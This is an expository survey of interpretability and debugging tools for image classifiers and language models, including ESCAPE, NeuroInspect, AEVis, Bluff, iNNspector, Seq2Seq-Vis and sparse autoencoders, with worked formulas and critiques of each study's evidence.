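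Huang and colleagues examined the same classes in GoogLeNet with ConceptExplainer, which finds concepts automatically because it is meant for people without expertise in deep learning. It takes 50 images from each class, cuts them into segments of several sizes and groups segments with similar activations into ten candidate concepts. After filtering, 143 classes gave 1,211 concepts. The system then clusters these across classes to show which ones are shared, such as a stripe concept common to zebras and lionfish.

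The confusion matrix showed that the network had classified 11 images labelled "tiger cat" as "tiger". When the researchers opened these images in a usage scenario, all 11 appeared to show tigers. The network had used the stripes to identify the right animal, and the labels were wrong. Weakening its response to stripes might have brought its predictions closer to the labels but made it worse at recognising tigers. The obvious repair is to relabel the images, but Huang and colleagues don't report retraining the network on corrected labels or any gain in accuracy.

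This doesn't rule out real confusion between striped cats, and the two systems used different networks and samples. But Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues later found tigers among the "tiger cat" images too, so the photographs are worth checking before blaming stripes for these errors.

Ten people who weren't experts in deep learning tried ConceptExplainer in sessions that averaged 86 minutes. Two noticed without prompting that tigers were mislabeled. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether they would have noticed as quickly by scrolling through the misclassified photographs.

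Some errors seemed to occur because the network relied on an object's surroundings. GoogLeNet classified one photograph of zebras as a llama. The zebras were very small, and the main concepts in the image were grass and sky. The network seems to have used the background because too few stripes were visible to identify the animals, but no experiment changed the background to test this.

### Taking the grass out of "dog"

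A diagnosis is easier to check when the fault was introduced deliberately. *ESCAPE* (Ahn, Lin and colleagues, 2023) removed training images from a set of cat and dog photographs until grass, people and blue objects appeared mostly with dogs, and cages and red or pink objects appeared mostly with cats. A network trained on this set should tend to mistake a cat on grass for a dog.

ESCAPE shows images from all four combinations of true and predicted class side by side. An analyst who selects a region of latent space can see, for example, that the misclassified cats there are sitting on grass, like the correctly classified dogs. The analyst then selects image segments that show grass, and the system averages their activations into a concept vector. Averaging replaces the linear classifier in TCAV and is quicker to compute. A plot shows how unevenly each concept occurs in the two classes and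 how strongly it influences the wrong predictions.

The repair removes the concept from the activations of the training images most associated with it. For an image with activations *v*:

new v = v − ((v · c) / (c · c)) × c

If v is (3, 1) and c is (1, 1), then v · c is 4 and c · c is 2. The method subtracts 2 × (1, 1) from v and leaves (1, −1), which has no component in the direction of c. Removing "grass" in this way from 200 images cut the imbalance between dogs and cats by about half.

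| Repair | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.918 |
| Remove "grass" from 200 images | 0.932 |
| Remove "person" from 100 images | 0.922 |
| Apply the method to 200 random images | 0.915 |

The control in the last row makes it less likely that any change to 200 images would have helped. A second control could have removed a random direction from the same grassy photographs. The gain of 1.4 percentage points is also small. It amounts to at most about 36 images, since the original dataset had only 2,600, and Ahn and colleagues don't report repeated runs. On the original data, without the strengthened bias, removing "grass" raised accuracy from 0.880 to 0.887.

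The researchers also ran a controlled study with 22 people who had experience in machine learning or statistics. Eleven used ESCAPE, and the other 11 used a confusion matrix with a list of images. Eight ESCAPE users found the link between cages and cats, compared with two people in the other group. For the link between grass and dogs, it was seven compared with one, and for people and dogs, six compared with four. Ahn and colleagues had planted these links, so they could score the answers as right or wrong instead of asking participants whether the system seemed useful.

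### Reducing the influence of a few neurons

ESCAPE starts from a concept that a person has noticed. NeuroInspect starts from the neurons behind the errors and asks afterwards what they represent.

For each misclassified image, Ju and colleagues look for the smallest change to the last layer's inputs that would produce the correct answer. They add a number to each neuron's activation, then adjust these numbers to minimise the usual loss plus a penalty on their size. The penalty pushes most of the numbers to zero. A large positive number means the neuron's activation was too weak for the correct class, and a negative one means it was too strong. They suspect the errors come from the neurons that most often rank in the top five.

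A suspect neuron may be polysemantic, so a single picture of what it detects could mix several things together. NeuroInspect therefore generates a separate image for each class. It starts from random noise and changes the pixels to increase both the neuron's activation and the score of the chosen class. CLIP, a network trained on 400 million pairs of images and sentences, steers the image towards one that matches the class's name. For the ResNet-18 neuron described earlier, this gives separate pictures of bridges, animal faces and saltshakers.

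People found these images easier to understand than the standard kind. Eight computer vision practitioners chose them 80 percent of the time, although 20 people outside the field chose them only slightly more often than a version without CLIP (43 percent to 40). The images can still be misleading, because CLIP can add things that the neuron doesn't detect. When the prompt for one class included the words "trumpet, trump", the image contained Donald Trump's face.

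After an analyst chooses the neurons that seem irrelevant to a class, NeuroInspect retrains the output layer to reduce their influence. It measures a neuron's influence by comparing the class's share of the softmax output with and without the neuron. Suppose a network has two classes, "sweet pea" and "rose", which would each get 50 percent without neuron *k*. Neuron *k* detects watermarks and adds 2 to the score for "sweet pea" and nothing to the score for "rose". The share of "sweet pea" rises to 88 percent, so the ratio is 0.88/0.5, or 1.76. If the neuron added 2 to both scores, the shares would stay at 50 percent and the ratio would be 1. During retraining, a penalty pushes the ratio towards a chosen target. The penalty therefore depends on the neuron's weight for the class relative to its weights for the other classes.

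In a real example, Ju and colleagues found a neuron that responded to watermarks in photographs of sweet peas in Flowers102, a dataset with 102 kinds of flower. They also used Food101, which has 101 kinds of food. For the worst-performing class in each dataset, they looked at images for the 30 highest-ranked neurons and chose three neurons to edit.

- In Flowers102, accuracy on the worst class rose from 33.33 to 58.33 percent, while average accuracy fell from 84.66 to 84.26 percent. Giving the classes different weights in the loss, a standard remedy, left the worst class at 33.33 percent.
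- In Food101, accuracy on the worst class rose from 43.2 to 58.0 percent. Class weighting raised it to 53.6 percent.

The two percentages for the flower class equal 4 and 7 out of 12, so the class may have had as few as 12 test images, with a gain of only three. The food class had 250 test images, so the gain was 37, but class weighting gained 26 without any diagnosis. Neither comparison includes a network in which the researchers edited three other neurons from the same list, so the results are weak evidence that the analyst's choice mattered.

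Tests with planted correlations are more convincing. In five experiments, every training image of one animal also contained a certain object or background, such as a chair with every dog, and the test images didn't. Editing the suspected neurons raised accuracy in all five experiments, by 3 to 23 percentage points. Simply shrinking the neurons' contributions to the class lowered accuracy in three.

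The Waterbird dataset is a harder test. In its training set, 95 percent of waterbirds appear against water and 95 percent of landbirds against land. The network's accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 66.04 percent. Ju and colleagues inspected 30 of its 2,048 neurons and edited six that seemed to detect water or forest. This raised the worst-group accuracy to 68.38 percent, or 72.43 percent when they also used the lowest class accuracy to choose when to stop training. DISC, which uses an extra collection of concept images, reached 83.64 percent.

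One likely reason for the gap is that many other neurons also carry information about the background, and a repair has to deal with every route by which the background reaches the output. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* found a few neurons that were critical for minority groups, but this doesn't mean that editing a few is enough for a repair, because damaging a few neurons can break a prediction that depends on all of them.

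### Concepts that nobody thinks to test

All these methods depend on a person recognising the concept. In the ESCAPE study, the concepts that participants reported were mostly right, with a precision of 0.75, but they found only 39 percent of the planted ones. Only one of the 22 participants noticed the red and pink objects, and only one noticed the blue ones. Ahn and colleagues point out that these colour biases were the weakest. Some participants also reasoned from common sense, for example that cats live indoors and so are likely to be near cages. This helps with concepts such as cages and grass, but common sense doesn't suggest a link between cats and the colour pink.

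A concept's name can also be narrower than what the network has learned. When an expert looked up the images most associated with "cage", some showed tiles, leashes, walls and rugs. The network had apparently learned a general stripe or grid pattern that includes cages. Adding photographs of dogs in cages might have left it just as likely to mistake a dog on a tiled floor for a cat.

Automatic extraction reduces the dependence on guesswork, but the extracted concepts can be hard to interpret. Some of ConceptExplainer's concepts were collections of patches with no common theme, and participants got stuck trying to make sense of them. These concepts may be noise, or they may be patterns that the network uses but people have no word for.

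The network under study also limits which concepts can be extracted reliably, because ConceptExtract trains its extractors on that network's own activations. With the lost-cargo network's activations, only about half of the top 50 patches retrieved for "dog" showed dogs, compared with about 90 percent with activations from VGG-16, a general image classifier. The lost-cargo network only has to separate cargo, road and background, a task that hardly requires it to represent dogs. An analyst therefore couldn't reliably use its latent space to check whether it missed dogs more often than boxes.

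### A direction that the network may not use

Like GRAPHIC's classifiers, a concept vector can pick out information that later layers ignore. TCAV tries to deal with this by measuring the vector's effect on the class score, but the accuracy of that measurement depends on how well the vector represents the concept.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, one for grass and one for dogs, and the "dog" score depends only on the dog neuron, so the score's gradient is (0, 1). An analyst collects photographs of grass, many of which include dogs, and compares them with random photographs. On average, the grass photographs have 2 more units of grass and 1 more unit of dog, so the concept vector points along (2, 1). The derivative of the score along this vector is 0 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 1, which is positive for every image. The TCAV score for grass is therefore 1.0, the maximum, even though grass has no effect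 on the prediction.

Training 20 vectors wouldn't expose the mistake, because random counterexamples would nearly always contain fewer dogs than the grass photographs. Using counterexamples with as many dogs would expose it, because the vector would point along (2, 0) and the derivative would be zero. Cropping the photographs to just the grass, as ESCAPE does, also helps, but a crop isn't a natural photograph. Ahn and colleagues found that segments and whole images lay far apart in latent space, and they had to rescale both before different concepts became easier to tell apart.

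Even a correct derivative describes only the effect of a tiny change to the current activations, so it doesn't show whether removing the concept would change the prediction. Participants in the ConceptExplainer study ran into this limitation when they asked questions the system couldn't answer. One asked why the network classified photographs of cabs correctly when all the concepts had negative influences, and another asked why it got some images wrong despite strong positive influences.

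A more direct test is to change the photograph, as Fröhlich and colleagues did when they recoloured the maple and oak leaves. For the tench, an analyst could replace the angler's hands and face with plain background and leave the fish untouched. If the "tench" score falls much further than it does when the same number of pixels are changed elsewhere in the background, the network was relying on the person.

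## At which layer does a prediction go wrong?

To find the layer where an error occurred, an analyst can run two similar images through the network, one that it classifies correctly and one that it doesn't, and compare their activations at every layer. If the activations match at the fifth layer and differ at the sixth, the sixth is the natural place to start looking. Editing a photograph can show which part of it the network relied on, but not where in the network the error occurred.

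The comparison is easiest with adversarial examples, which are images that someone has altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. The changes can be too small for a person to see, so the original and altered images are almost identical when they enter the network, yet the network labels them differently.

One common measure of how closely two lists of activations *a* and *b* agree is cosine similarity:

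similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here |a| is the length of *a* as a vector. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the similarity is 24 / (5 × 5), or 0.96. When no activation is negative, the similarity ranges from 0, for images that activate entirely different features, to 1, for images that activate the same features in the same proportions. It doesn't depend on the overall strength of the activations, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a similarity of 1.

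*Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) presents AEVis, a system built around such comparisons. The researchers designed it with two experts from the team that had won two adversarial-attack contests at the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference. One of the experts wanted to know whether the network's responses to the two images diverge at a few critical points or gradually, layer by layer.

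### How AEVis selects a datapath

Comparing every activation would include many that have little to do with the prediction. In one photograph of a Shetland sheepdog, the most active feature map in a layer of ResNet-101 detected a ball. AEVis therefore starts by extracting a datapath, the set of neurons and connections that carries the prediction. It looks for the set of neurons *S* that minimises this sum:

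(p(x) − p(x; S))² + λ|S|²

The network's prediction for image *x* is p(x), and p(x; S) is its prediction using only the neurons in *S*. The first term penalises any change in the prediction. The second term penalises the number of neurons in *S*, written |S|, and λ sets the strength of that penalty.

Suppose a layer has three feature maps, the full network gives "sheepdog" a share of 0.90, and λ is 0.01:

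| Feature maps kept | Prediction | First term | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head, ears, ball | 0.90 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Head, ears | 0.88 | 0.0004 | 0.04 | 0.0404 |
| Head | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.17 |

The pair has the lowest total, so the ball detector drops out however active it is.

A single layer can have more than a million neurons, so AEVis can't try every set. It selects whole feature maps instead, because all the neurons in a map detect the same feature, and it handles one layer at a time. It also gives each map a weight *z* between 0 and 1 in place of a yes-or-no choice, then estimates how much the prediction would change if the maps were turned down:

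p(x) − p(x; z) ≈ Σ (1 − z_j) × (a_j · g_j)

Here a_j is the list of activations in map *j*, and g_j is the list of the prediction's gradients with respect to those activations. If the ball map had an activation of 10 and a gradient of 0.001, it would contribute 0.01, while a head map with an activation of 4 and a gradient of 0.1 would contribute 0.4.

This is fast because AEVis computes the gradients only once, but it is an approximation. Each layer's selection also assumes that every other layer is complete, so the selections from all the layers together might not preserve the prediction.

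### From layers down to neurons

AEVis first draws the network as a diagram of about 50 boxes, each representing a layer or a group of layers. Each box contains a dot for every layer in it, and the dot is further right the more similar the two datapaths are at that layer. An analyst looks for the place where the dots move left, which shows that the datapaths are becoming less similar.

Opening a layer shows an Euler diagram, which separates the feature maps that belong to only one datapath from those in both. Colour can show how much more active each map is on the normal images. Opening a map shows its activations on a grid that corresponds to positions in the image.

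The analyst also needs to know what the map detects, so AEVis covers one small square of the image at a time, records how much the activation changes, and dims the parts that make little difference. Showing the patch that activates a neuron would help little, because from about the tenth layer of ResNet-101 the whole image influences every neuron.

On 1,000 test images, ResNet-101 correctly classified 96.3 percent of the originals and 0.9 percent of the altered versions. One expert investigated an altered image of a panda that the network had classified as a guenon, a kind of monkey, along with ten other panda images with the same error. The similarity between the network's responses to the normal and altered images was almost 1 in the early layers, dropped sharply at one layer, and fell to 0 towards the output. At the layer where it dropped, the feature map that differed most between the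 two detected black patches that look like panda ears. It responded to the ears in the normal images but not in the altered ones, and a panda-face detector in the next layer failed too. Liu and colleagues identified the undetected ears as the root cause of the error.

### What the 2020 version changed

Two years later, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2020) published an extended system under the same title, *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*. They had found that datapaths are partly random. In a small CIFAR-10 network, they extracted two equally good datapaths for the same picture of a deer, each with a different deer-head detector. The datapaths of two images could therefore seem to diverge at a layer only because the algorithm had picked different detectors for the same feature.

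The new objective favours feature maps that the other images in the comparison already use:

(p(x) − p(x; z))² + λ|z| + γ Σ distance(z, z′)

Each z′ is a datapath that AEVis has already extracted for another image, and γ sets how strongly the algorithm favors maps from that datapath. AEVis no longer squares the size penalty, which speeds up the search. AEVis now trains the weights *z* for the whole network together.

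The analyst could use the dots to compare only two datapaths, so the researchers replaced them with three curves that run through the network diagram like rivers. The adversarial panda's curve runs between the curves for a normal panda and a normal monkey, and the analyst can see it leave the panda's curve and join the monkey's. The researchers also replaced the Euler diagram with a treemap, which divides a rectangle into nested cells.

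Contribution analysis is the most useful addition for finding causes. The analyst marks an active area in one feature map, and AEVis looks for the smallest set of earlier maps that preserves the activation there. Marking an area helps because a map may respond to several things in the image. In one example, the earlier map that explained the suspicious activation ranked third when AEVis analyzed the whole later map and first when it analyzed only the marked area.

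### Tracing the panda's error back from the output

The same expert used the new system to analyze the same panda image again. For comparison, AEVis selected from ten guenon photographs the one whose datapath was most similar to the adversarial panda's.

Near the output, the feature map that contributed most to "monkey" detects monkeys in various situations. On the panda, it was active in the top right corner, where the expert could see no monkey. He traced that area back to an earlier map that detects monkey faces, and noticed that the corner had a dark strip with a lighter patch on each side, rather like a monkey's nose and cheeks. But the map hadn't responded to the same strip in the original photograph. One step further back, he found a map that detects animals' eyes. The altered pixels had produced a small spot that looked like an eye, in about the right position above the "nose".

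This explained why the network predicted a monkey, but not why it no longer recognized a panda. The expert marked the ear area in the inactive ear detector and looked for its main contributor at the layer where the curves began to diverge. The main contributor was a feature map that detects boundaries between black and white, and it had missed the outline of the ear. He traced the error from two later layers to the same map and concluded that this missed outline was the root cause.

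In a second, similar case, the network classified a cannon as a racket. A wheel detector had failed, and the expert traced the failure to an earlier map that no longer detected the wheel's shafts. He could only speculate that the altered pixels had blurred the shafts' edges.

### Where a fault shows and where it arises

The 2018 analysis correctly located a large difference at the ear detector, which did not activate, and identified this as the root cause of the panda error. The 2020 analysis traced the detector's inactivity to a failure in an earlier layer.

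A layer can look normal and still pass on the difference that causes the error. Suppose a layer has 1,000 activations, all equal to 1 for the normal image. For the altered image, the first half are 1.05 and the second half are 0.95. The cosine similarity between the two sets of activations is about 0.999, so the layer appears unaffected. If a neuron in the next layer adds up the first half and subtracts the second, its output is 0 for the normal image and 525 − 475 = 50 for the altered one. The difference becomes obvious only in that next layer, although the neuron there has just combined the small changes it received.

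The cause may also be in a much earlier layer. In ResNet-101, skip connections carry activations past some layers, so a difference in one layer may come directly from a distant one. This was one reason the experts asked for contribution analysis.

Even the boundary detector may not be the source of the error on the panda image. The attacker changed the pixels, and the detector may simply have applied its weights to them. An analyst could copy the detector's activations from the normal panda into the run with the altered one and see whether the prediction returns to "panda". If it did, the detector would be on the path from the altered pixels to the error, though not necessarily at its start. Cao and colleagues report no such test, and they didn't repair the network.

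For some errors, it is unclear at which layer the prediction goes wrong. In the 2018 study, the other expert gave the altered panda image to a different network, VGG-16, which classified it as a beagle with a probability of only 0.46. He found no obvious point where the image's datapath joined that of normal beagle images, so he relied on experience and chose a late layer to examine. In that layer, a detector for beagles' black noses was responding to the panda's black ear.

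### Testing the extracted datapaths

Nobody knows the true datapath of an image, so Cao and colleagues tested whether their method found the expected pattern, in which the altered image's datapath leaves its original class and joins the wrong one. At each layer *i*, they computed:

diff(i) = distance(altered, original) − distance(altered, target)

The target is a normal image from the class that the network wrongly predicted. The pattern counted as present if this difference rose at each of the last eight layers and was highest in the final one. Each altered image was compared with 20 targets, which were ranked by how similar their datapaths were to its own. The top-5 score is the average number of the five most similar targets that show the pattern, so its maximum is 5. The baseline was distillation guided routing (DGR), an earlier extraction method.

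| Images | Score | DGR | AEVis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 classes | Top-1 | 0.011 | 0.042 |
| 100 classes | Top-3 | 0.064 | 0.123 |
| 100 classes | Top-5 | 0.123 | 0.209 |
| Pandas | Top-1 | 0.051 | 0.061 |
| Pandas | Top-3 | 0.111 | 0.222 |
| Pandas | Top-5 | 0.172 | 0.404 |

AEVis did better than DGR, but a top-5 score of 0.209 means the pattern appeared in only about 4 percent of the comparisons. The criterion is strict, since a single dip in eight layers counts as a failure. Even so, the panda example, whose curves part and join neatly, doesn't look typical. Datapaths also score higher for showing the pattern the researchers expected, which isn't evidence that the selected maps caused the error.

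*Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh et al., 2021) raises the more basic objection that a small set of neurons can preserve a prediction without having produced it. Suppose a neuron receives 2 from one input and −3 from another. The sum is −1, so ReLU sets the neuron's output to zero, and the neuron contributes nothing. If the algorithm removes the second input, the output becomes 2, and the neuron may now help preserve the prediction.

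To show that this can happen, they wrote a pruning algorithm that deliberately looks for such neurons. When it kept a tenth of VGG-16's neurons, about 69 percent of those it kept had been silent in the original network. For DGR with its usual starting values, the figure was about 8 percent. The 2020 version of AEVis solves its selection problem the same way DGR does, so its datapaths may also contain some of these neurons.

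Khakzar and colleagues recommend selecting neurons by their contribution to the output, and one of their two measures is the magnitude of the product of activation and gradient. The 2018 version of AEVis used almost the same quantity. It is zero for a silent feature map, so that version never selects one and avoids this fault.

### Bluff: what an attack adds to the usual pathways

AEVis compares a few images at a time. *Bluff* (Das, Park and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that summarises hundreds, including more than 900 altered images for a single class. The system covers one network, InceptionV1, and one attack, projected gradient descent, at ten strengths.

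Bluff treats each feature map as a neuron. A neuron's importance for a set of images is the median of its highest activation in each image. If a neuron's importance is 2 for normal panda images and 7 for altered ones, the attack has excited it by 5. A negative difference means the attack has inhibited it. A connection's influence is the median, over the images, of the strongest signal it carries in each one.

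The display shows neurons that are important for the original class, the wrongly predicted class or both. It puts neurons that are important only for altered images in a separate red group. The analyst can highlight the neurons and connections that the attack excites or inhibits most.

When the attack makes the network classify a giant panda as an armadillo, one of the neurons it excites detects brown birds. Das and colleagues suggest that this is because a small, round, brown body is closer to an armadillo than to a panda. The attack also excites neurons in later layers that detect scales, bumps and mesh, and together these outweigh the evidence for "panda". Bluff shows many neurons each adding a little evidence for the wrong class, whereas AEVis led the expert to a single missed outline.

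The number of red neurons an attack activates depends on its strength. For panda images classified as armadillos, the weaker of two attacks activated 29 red neurons and the stronger one 8. For ambulances classified as street signs, the numbers were 42 and 16. The researchers conclude that weak attacks rely on many unrelated features. But Bluff uses only the altered images that fooled the network, and a weak attack probably fools it on fewer of them, so the panda images may differ between the two attacks.

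Bluff also selects neurons by activation, the method that picked out the ball in the sheepdog photograph. Taking the median across pictures removes a ball that appears in one of them, but not a background that appears in most. Das and colleagues had not yet tested whether deleting the highlighted neurons would restore the right answer, but they planned to add a deletion feature and run user studies.

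### Ordinary errors and iNNspector

For an ordinary error, an analyst has no almost identical image that the network classifies correctly. The analyst could compare a misclassified image of a red panda in a tree with a correctly classified image of one on the ground, but the activations would differ from the first layer onward because one image is full of leaves. To interpret that difference, the analyst would need to know how much the activations for two correctly classified red panda images usually differ at each layer.

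iNNspector takes a different approach and compares versions of a model. Spinner and colleagues start from everything that a series of training experiments produces, which they divide into four kinds of data:

- structures, such as the layers of a model and the family tree of its versions
- single numbers, such as accuracy and batch size
- lists and grids of numbers, such as images, weights and activations
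- functions, such as convolution and ReLU

TensorBoard, a widely used tool, puts the diagram of the network and the measurements in separate tabs. In iNNspector, developers reach the measurements by navigating the structure. The top level shows a family tree that links each model to the versions derived from it. Opening a model shows its layers, and opening a layer shows its most notable neurons and the strongest weights that lead to them. The developer can apply a tool, such as a histogram, to any of these to chart its data.

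iNNspector also searches for anomalies. It calculates statistics such as variance and skew for each set of weights or activations and passes them up to the layer and the model, where colour marks unusual values. A developer can therefore start with a suspicious model and follow the colour down to a layer.

Spinner and colleagues demonstrate this in three use cases. In the first, a developer needs a small, fast image classifier. In one candidate, the second layer's weights vary more and more during training, while many values in the third layer stay close to zero. He interprets this as a bottleneck in the second layer and shifts capacity between the two layers. The new models perform better, though the paper gives no figures.

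The other two cases involve variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short list of numbers and reconstruct the image from those numbers. Training balances reconstruction quality against making the compressed numbers follow a normal distribution, so that random numbers from that distribution also produce plausible images. In the second use case, a developer compares different weightings of these two goals. The compressed numbers have a variance of 2.02 with 25 percent of the weight on reconstruction and 12.38 with 90 percent.

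In the third case, no balance works. The compressed numbers are heavily skewed, and the colours lead the developer to two layers that set their distribution. A histogram contains no negative values, although a normal distribution centred on zero should have as many negative values as positive ones. The diagram of the layer's operations shows that he had mistakenly put a ReLU after it. Here the fault is in the layer itself, and the developer can confirm this by reading the architecture, which was impossible for the panda's missing ear. The researchers report that removing the ReLU and retraining worked.

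### What four participants did with iNNspector

Spinner and colleagues then gave the use cases to four people in sessions of about two hours. Three had several years of experience in deep learning, and two had taken part in the interviews that shaped the system. All the models had already been trained on MNIST digits. The researchers explained the interface and helped when someone got stuck.

All four participants reached the goals of the first two use cases, in 22 to 40 minutes. The fastest was the least experienced, and his analysis was less thorough. The third use case was optional. It was easier than the original problem because the participants also received a version without the ReLU and had to say what had changed. They found the difference by comparing the two architectures, but didn't see much improvement in the results. The researchers suggest both versions produced blurry images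 because they compressed each digit into only ten numbers.

The iNNspector study shows that people could find a known difference between two models, but not that they could trace a symptom to an unknown cause. It also had no comparison group. The participants thought iNNspector saved time compared with their usual tools, but they were judging from memory. Three found it complex enough to need training, and three wanted a confusion matrix, which the researchers later added.

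### Newer tools for locating the layer

Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues recommend using ChannelExplorer to move from layer to layer until the feature maps behave unexpectedly, such as by responding to unimportant parts of the image. They note that faults cascade through later layers, and suggest that retraining from the layer where the unexpected behavior was found to the output may fix them. This could fail if the analyst works back from the output and stops at the first strange layer, because the source may be in an earlier layer, which the retraining leaves unchanged. It is safer to keep going back until the layers look normal again, although a normal-looking layer can still pass on a fault.

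*Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025) locates errors more coarsely. It divides an image classifier into an encoder, which turns the image into activations, and a head, which turns those activations into a class. A vision-language model, which connects images with text, then helps determine which part caused an error and which concepts the classifier failed to recognise. If the classifier often misses wheels, for example, the developer can retrain it on more pictures with wheels. Repeating the test with the classifier divided at different layers could narrow down the location of the error. But the encoder and the head may both be at fault for the same image, so repairing only one of them might not correct the prediction.

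## Which component of a language model made the mistake?

Unlike an image classifier, which gives one answer per photograph, a language model builds its answer one word at a time, and each word becomes part of the input for the next. One wrong word can therefore spoil the rest of a sentence. An analyst has to find the first wrong word, then work out which component caused it.

This was easier in the translation models of the 2010s, because their components had separate jobs. Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Seq2Seq-Vis*, present a debugging tool that divides translation into five stages:

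1. The encoder turns each word of the source sentence into a list of numbers, called a state, which also reflects the surrounding words.
2. The decoder does the same for the words of the translation so far.
3. Attention compares the decoder's latest state with every encoder state, to determine which source words matter for the next word.
4. Prediction combines the decoder's state with a weighted average of the encoder states, and gives every word in the target language a probability.
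5. Beam search uses these probabilities to assemble a sentence.

Attention takes the dot product of the decoder's state with each encoder state, and softmax turns the results into weights. Three source words with dot products of 3, 1 and 0 get about 84, 11 and 4 percent of the attention.

Beam search is necessary because the most probable next word can lead to a poor sentence. Suppose that after "when it gets", a model gives "to" a probability of 0.40 and "dark" 0.38. If the best continuation has a probability of 0.5 after "to" and 0.8 after "dark", the combined probabilities are 0.20 and about 0.30. A search that keeps only the best partial sentence drops "dark" and never reaches the better translation. Beam search keeps the best K partial sentences at each step, so a larger K makes this mistake less likely.

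### A missing word

The main usage scenario in *Seq2Seq-Vis* is a mistake of this kind. A German sentence should be translated as "The longest journeys begin, when it gets dark in the streets". The model instead produces "The longest journey begins, when it gets to the streets", leaving out "dunkel" ("dark"). The analyst tests each stage in turn to find the cause.

She relies on examples for the encoder and decoder because a state is just a long list of numbers. The tool stores the states for 50,000 training sentences and retrieves the twenty closest to any state she selects.

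| Stage | What the analyst finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | The states closest to "dunkel" mostly come from similar uses of the word | Cleared |
| Decoder | Training sentences with similar states continue with "dark", "darker" or "darkness" | Cleared |
| Attention | The link to "dunkel" is very strong at the point where "dark" should appear | Cleared |
| Prediction | "To" is slightly more probable than "dark" | A near miss |
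| Beam search | The search tree never includes "dark" | Blamed |

She then clicks on "dark" in the list of probable words, which forces the search to use it, and the model completes the sentence correctly.

Forcing the missing word is an intervention, so it gives stronger evidence than the lists of similar states. Those lists show what a state resembles, but not whether the next stage can use it. Forcing the word shows that the model could finish the sentence once it had that word.

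Beam search may not be the only cause of the error, since it would have kept "dark" if the prediction stage had ranked it first. Strobelt and colleagues attribute the error to the search because the model gives the correct sentence as a whole a higher probability. This is the right criterion, because if the wrong sentence had the higher total, even a perfect search would have returned it, and the fault would lie in the probabilities. The researchers expect that a larger K would probably have kept "dark", but the scenario ends without a wider search to confirm this.

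Forcing a word can also hide a deeper cause. In another example, a translation model repeats the phrase "in Stuttgart", and a projection shows its decoder states returning to almost the same place after each repetition. Strobelt and colleagues note that such loops are common in models with too little training or too few parameters. The analyst can break the loop by forcing a different word, but this doesn't correct either problem.

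### What changed with transformers

Most language models today are transformers, and many have no separate encoder and decoder. A single stack of layers processes the prompt and the answer as one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Attention layers move information between token positions, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process the information at each position with collections of neurons (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*).

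These layers communicate through the residual stream, a shared list of activations at each token position. Each component reads the stream and adds its output to it:

new stream = old stream + output of the component

The stream works like the skip connections in ResNet-101, so a late layer can use what the first layer wrote to it. Lindsey and colleagues found cases where features in the first layer affected the output directly. A later component can also cancel what an earlier one added. An analyst therefore can't rule out components one by one as in the translation example, because dozens of them may have made the wrong word more likely while others made it less likely.

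Attention has also become more complicated, because each attention layer contains several heads that calculate their own weights. For every position, a head computes a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one position's query with another's key determines how strongly the first position attends to the second, and the value is the information the head copies from the second position to the first.

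An attention weight shows how much of a word's value a head copies, but not how much that value affects the model's answer. A display that draws the weights as lines between words can therefore mislead. Suppose a head gives one word a weight of 0.9 and another a weight of 0.1, and at full weight their values would add 0.1 and 5 to the score of the wrong answer. The first word contributes 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, while the second contributes 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, more than five times as much, even though its line is thinner.

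Analysts can also misread what information an attention head is retrieving. Strobelt and colleagues show a correct translation in which attention for the English word "he" falls on the German "er", as expected, but also on "gesprochen" ("spoken"), a verb at the far end of the clause. The decoder was already preparing for the next word, "spoke". If the pronoun had been wrong, an analyst might have blamed the link to the verb. In a transformer, a position can also hold information about words that haven't appeared yet. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model writing a rhyming couplet and found that it stored possible rhymes for the end of the second line at the line break before it. A display of attention weights would show attention to the line break, but not the rhymes stored there.

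### Switching off groups of neurons

An analyst can look at the neurons in the MLP layers instead, if someone has worked out what they respond to. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, did this for every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained another model of about the same size to write the descriptions, which scored about as well as a human expert's on automated measures. Their organisation, Transluce, used the descriptions in Monitor, an interface that groups the most active neurons by topic and lets a user suppress a group.

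A well-known target for this kind of repair is the false claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. The date 9/11 comes after 9/8, and Bible verse 9:11 comes after 9:8, so neurons that respond to dates or verses could plausibly push a model towards the wrong answer. Suppressing those neurons would be a way to test this.

A reader's comment on *Introducing Transluce: A Letter from the Founders* describes a similar repair. The reader asked Llama how many "rs" there are in "berry", and it answered zero. Monitor showed that groups of neurons related to currency and Indian cities were active, apparently because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. When the reader suppressed these neurons, Llama correctly answered two.

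This neat explanation is based on a single test question. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so another attempt might have produced a different answer even without suppressing any neurons. A proper test would cover many words, measure accuracy with the currency neurons active and suppressed, and compare the result with the effect of suppressing the same number of randomly chosen neurons. It would also check whether the model could still answer questions about rupees with the currency neurons suppressed.

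### From neurons to features

A group labelled "currency" may do other things too, because superposition leaves many neurons responding to unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate these concepts. It is a small network that takes the activations *x* from one place in a language model, turns them into a much longer list *f*, and reconstructs the original activations from that list:

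f = ReLU(Wx + b), reconstruction = Vf

W, b and V are learned numbers. Training minimises a loss with two parts:

loss = |x − reconstruction|² + λ Σ f_i

The first part penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises active entries in *f*, so most are zero for any given input. Each entry is a feature, which researchers label by reading the passages that activate it most.

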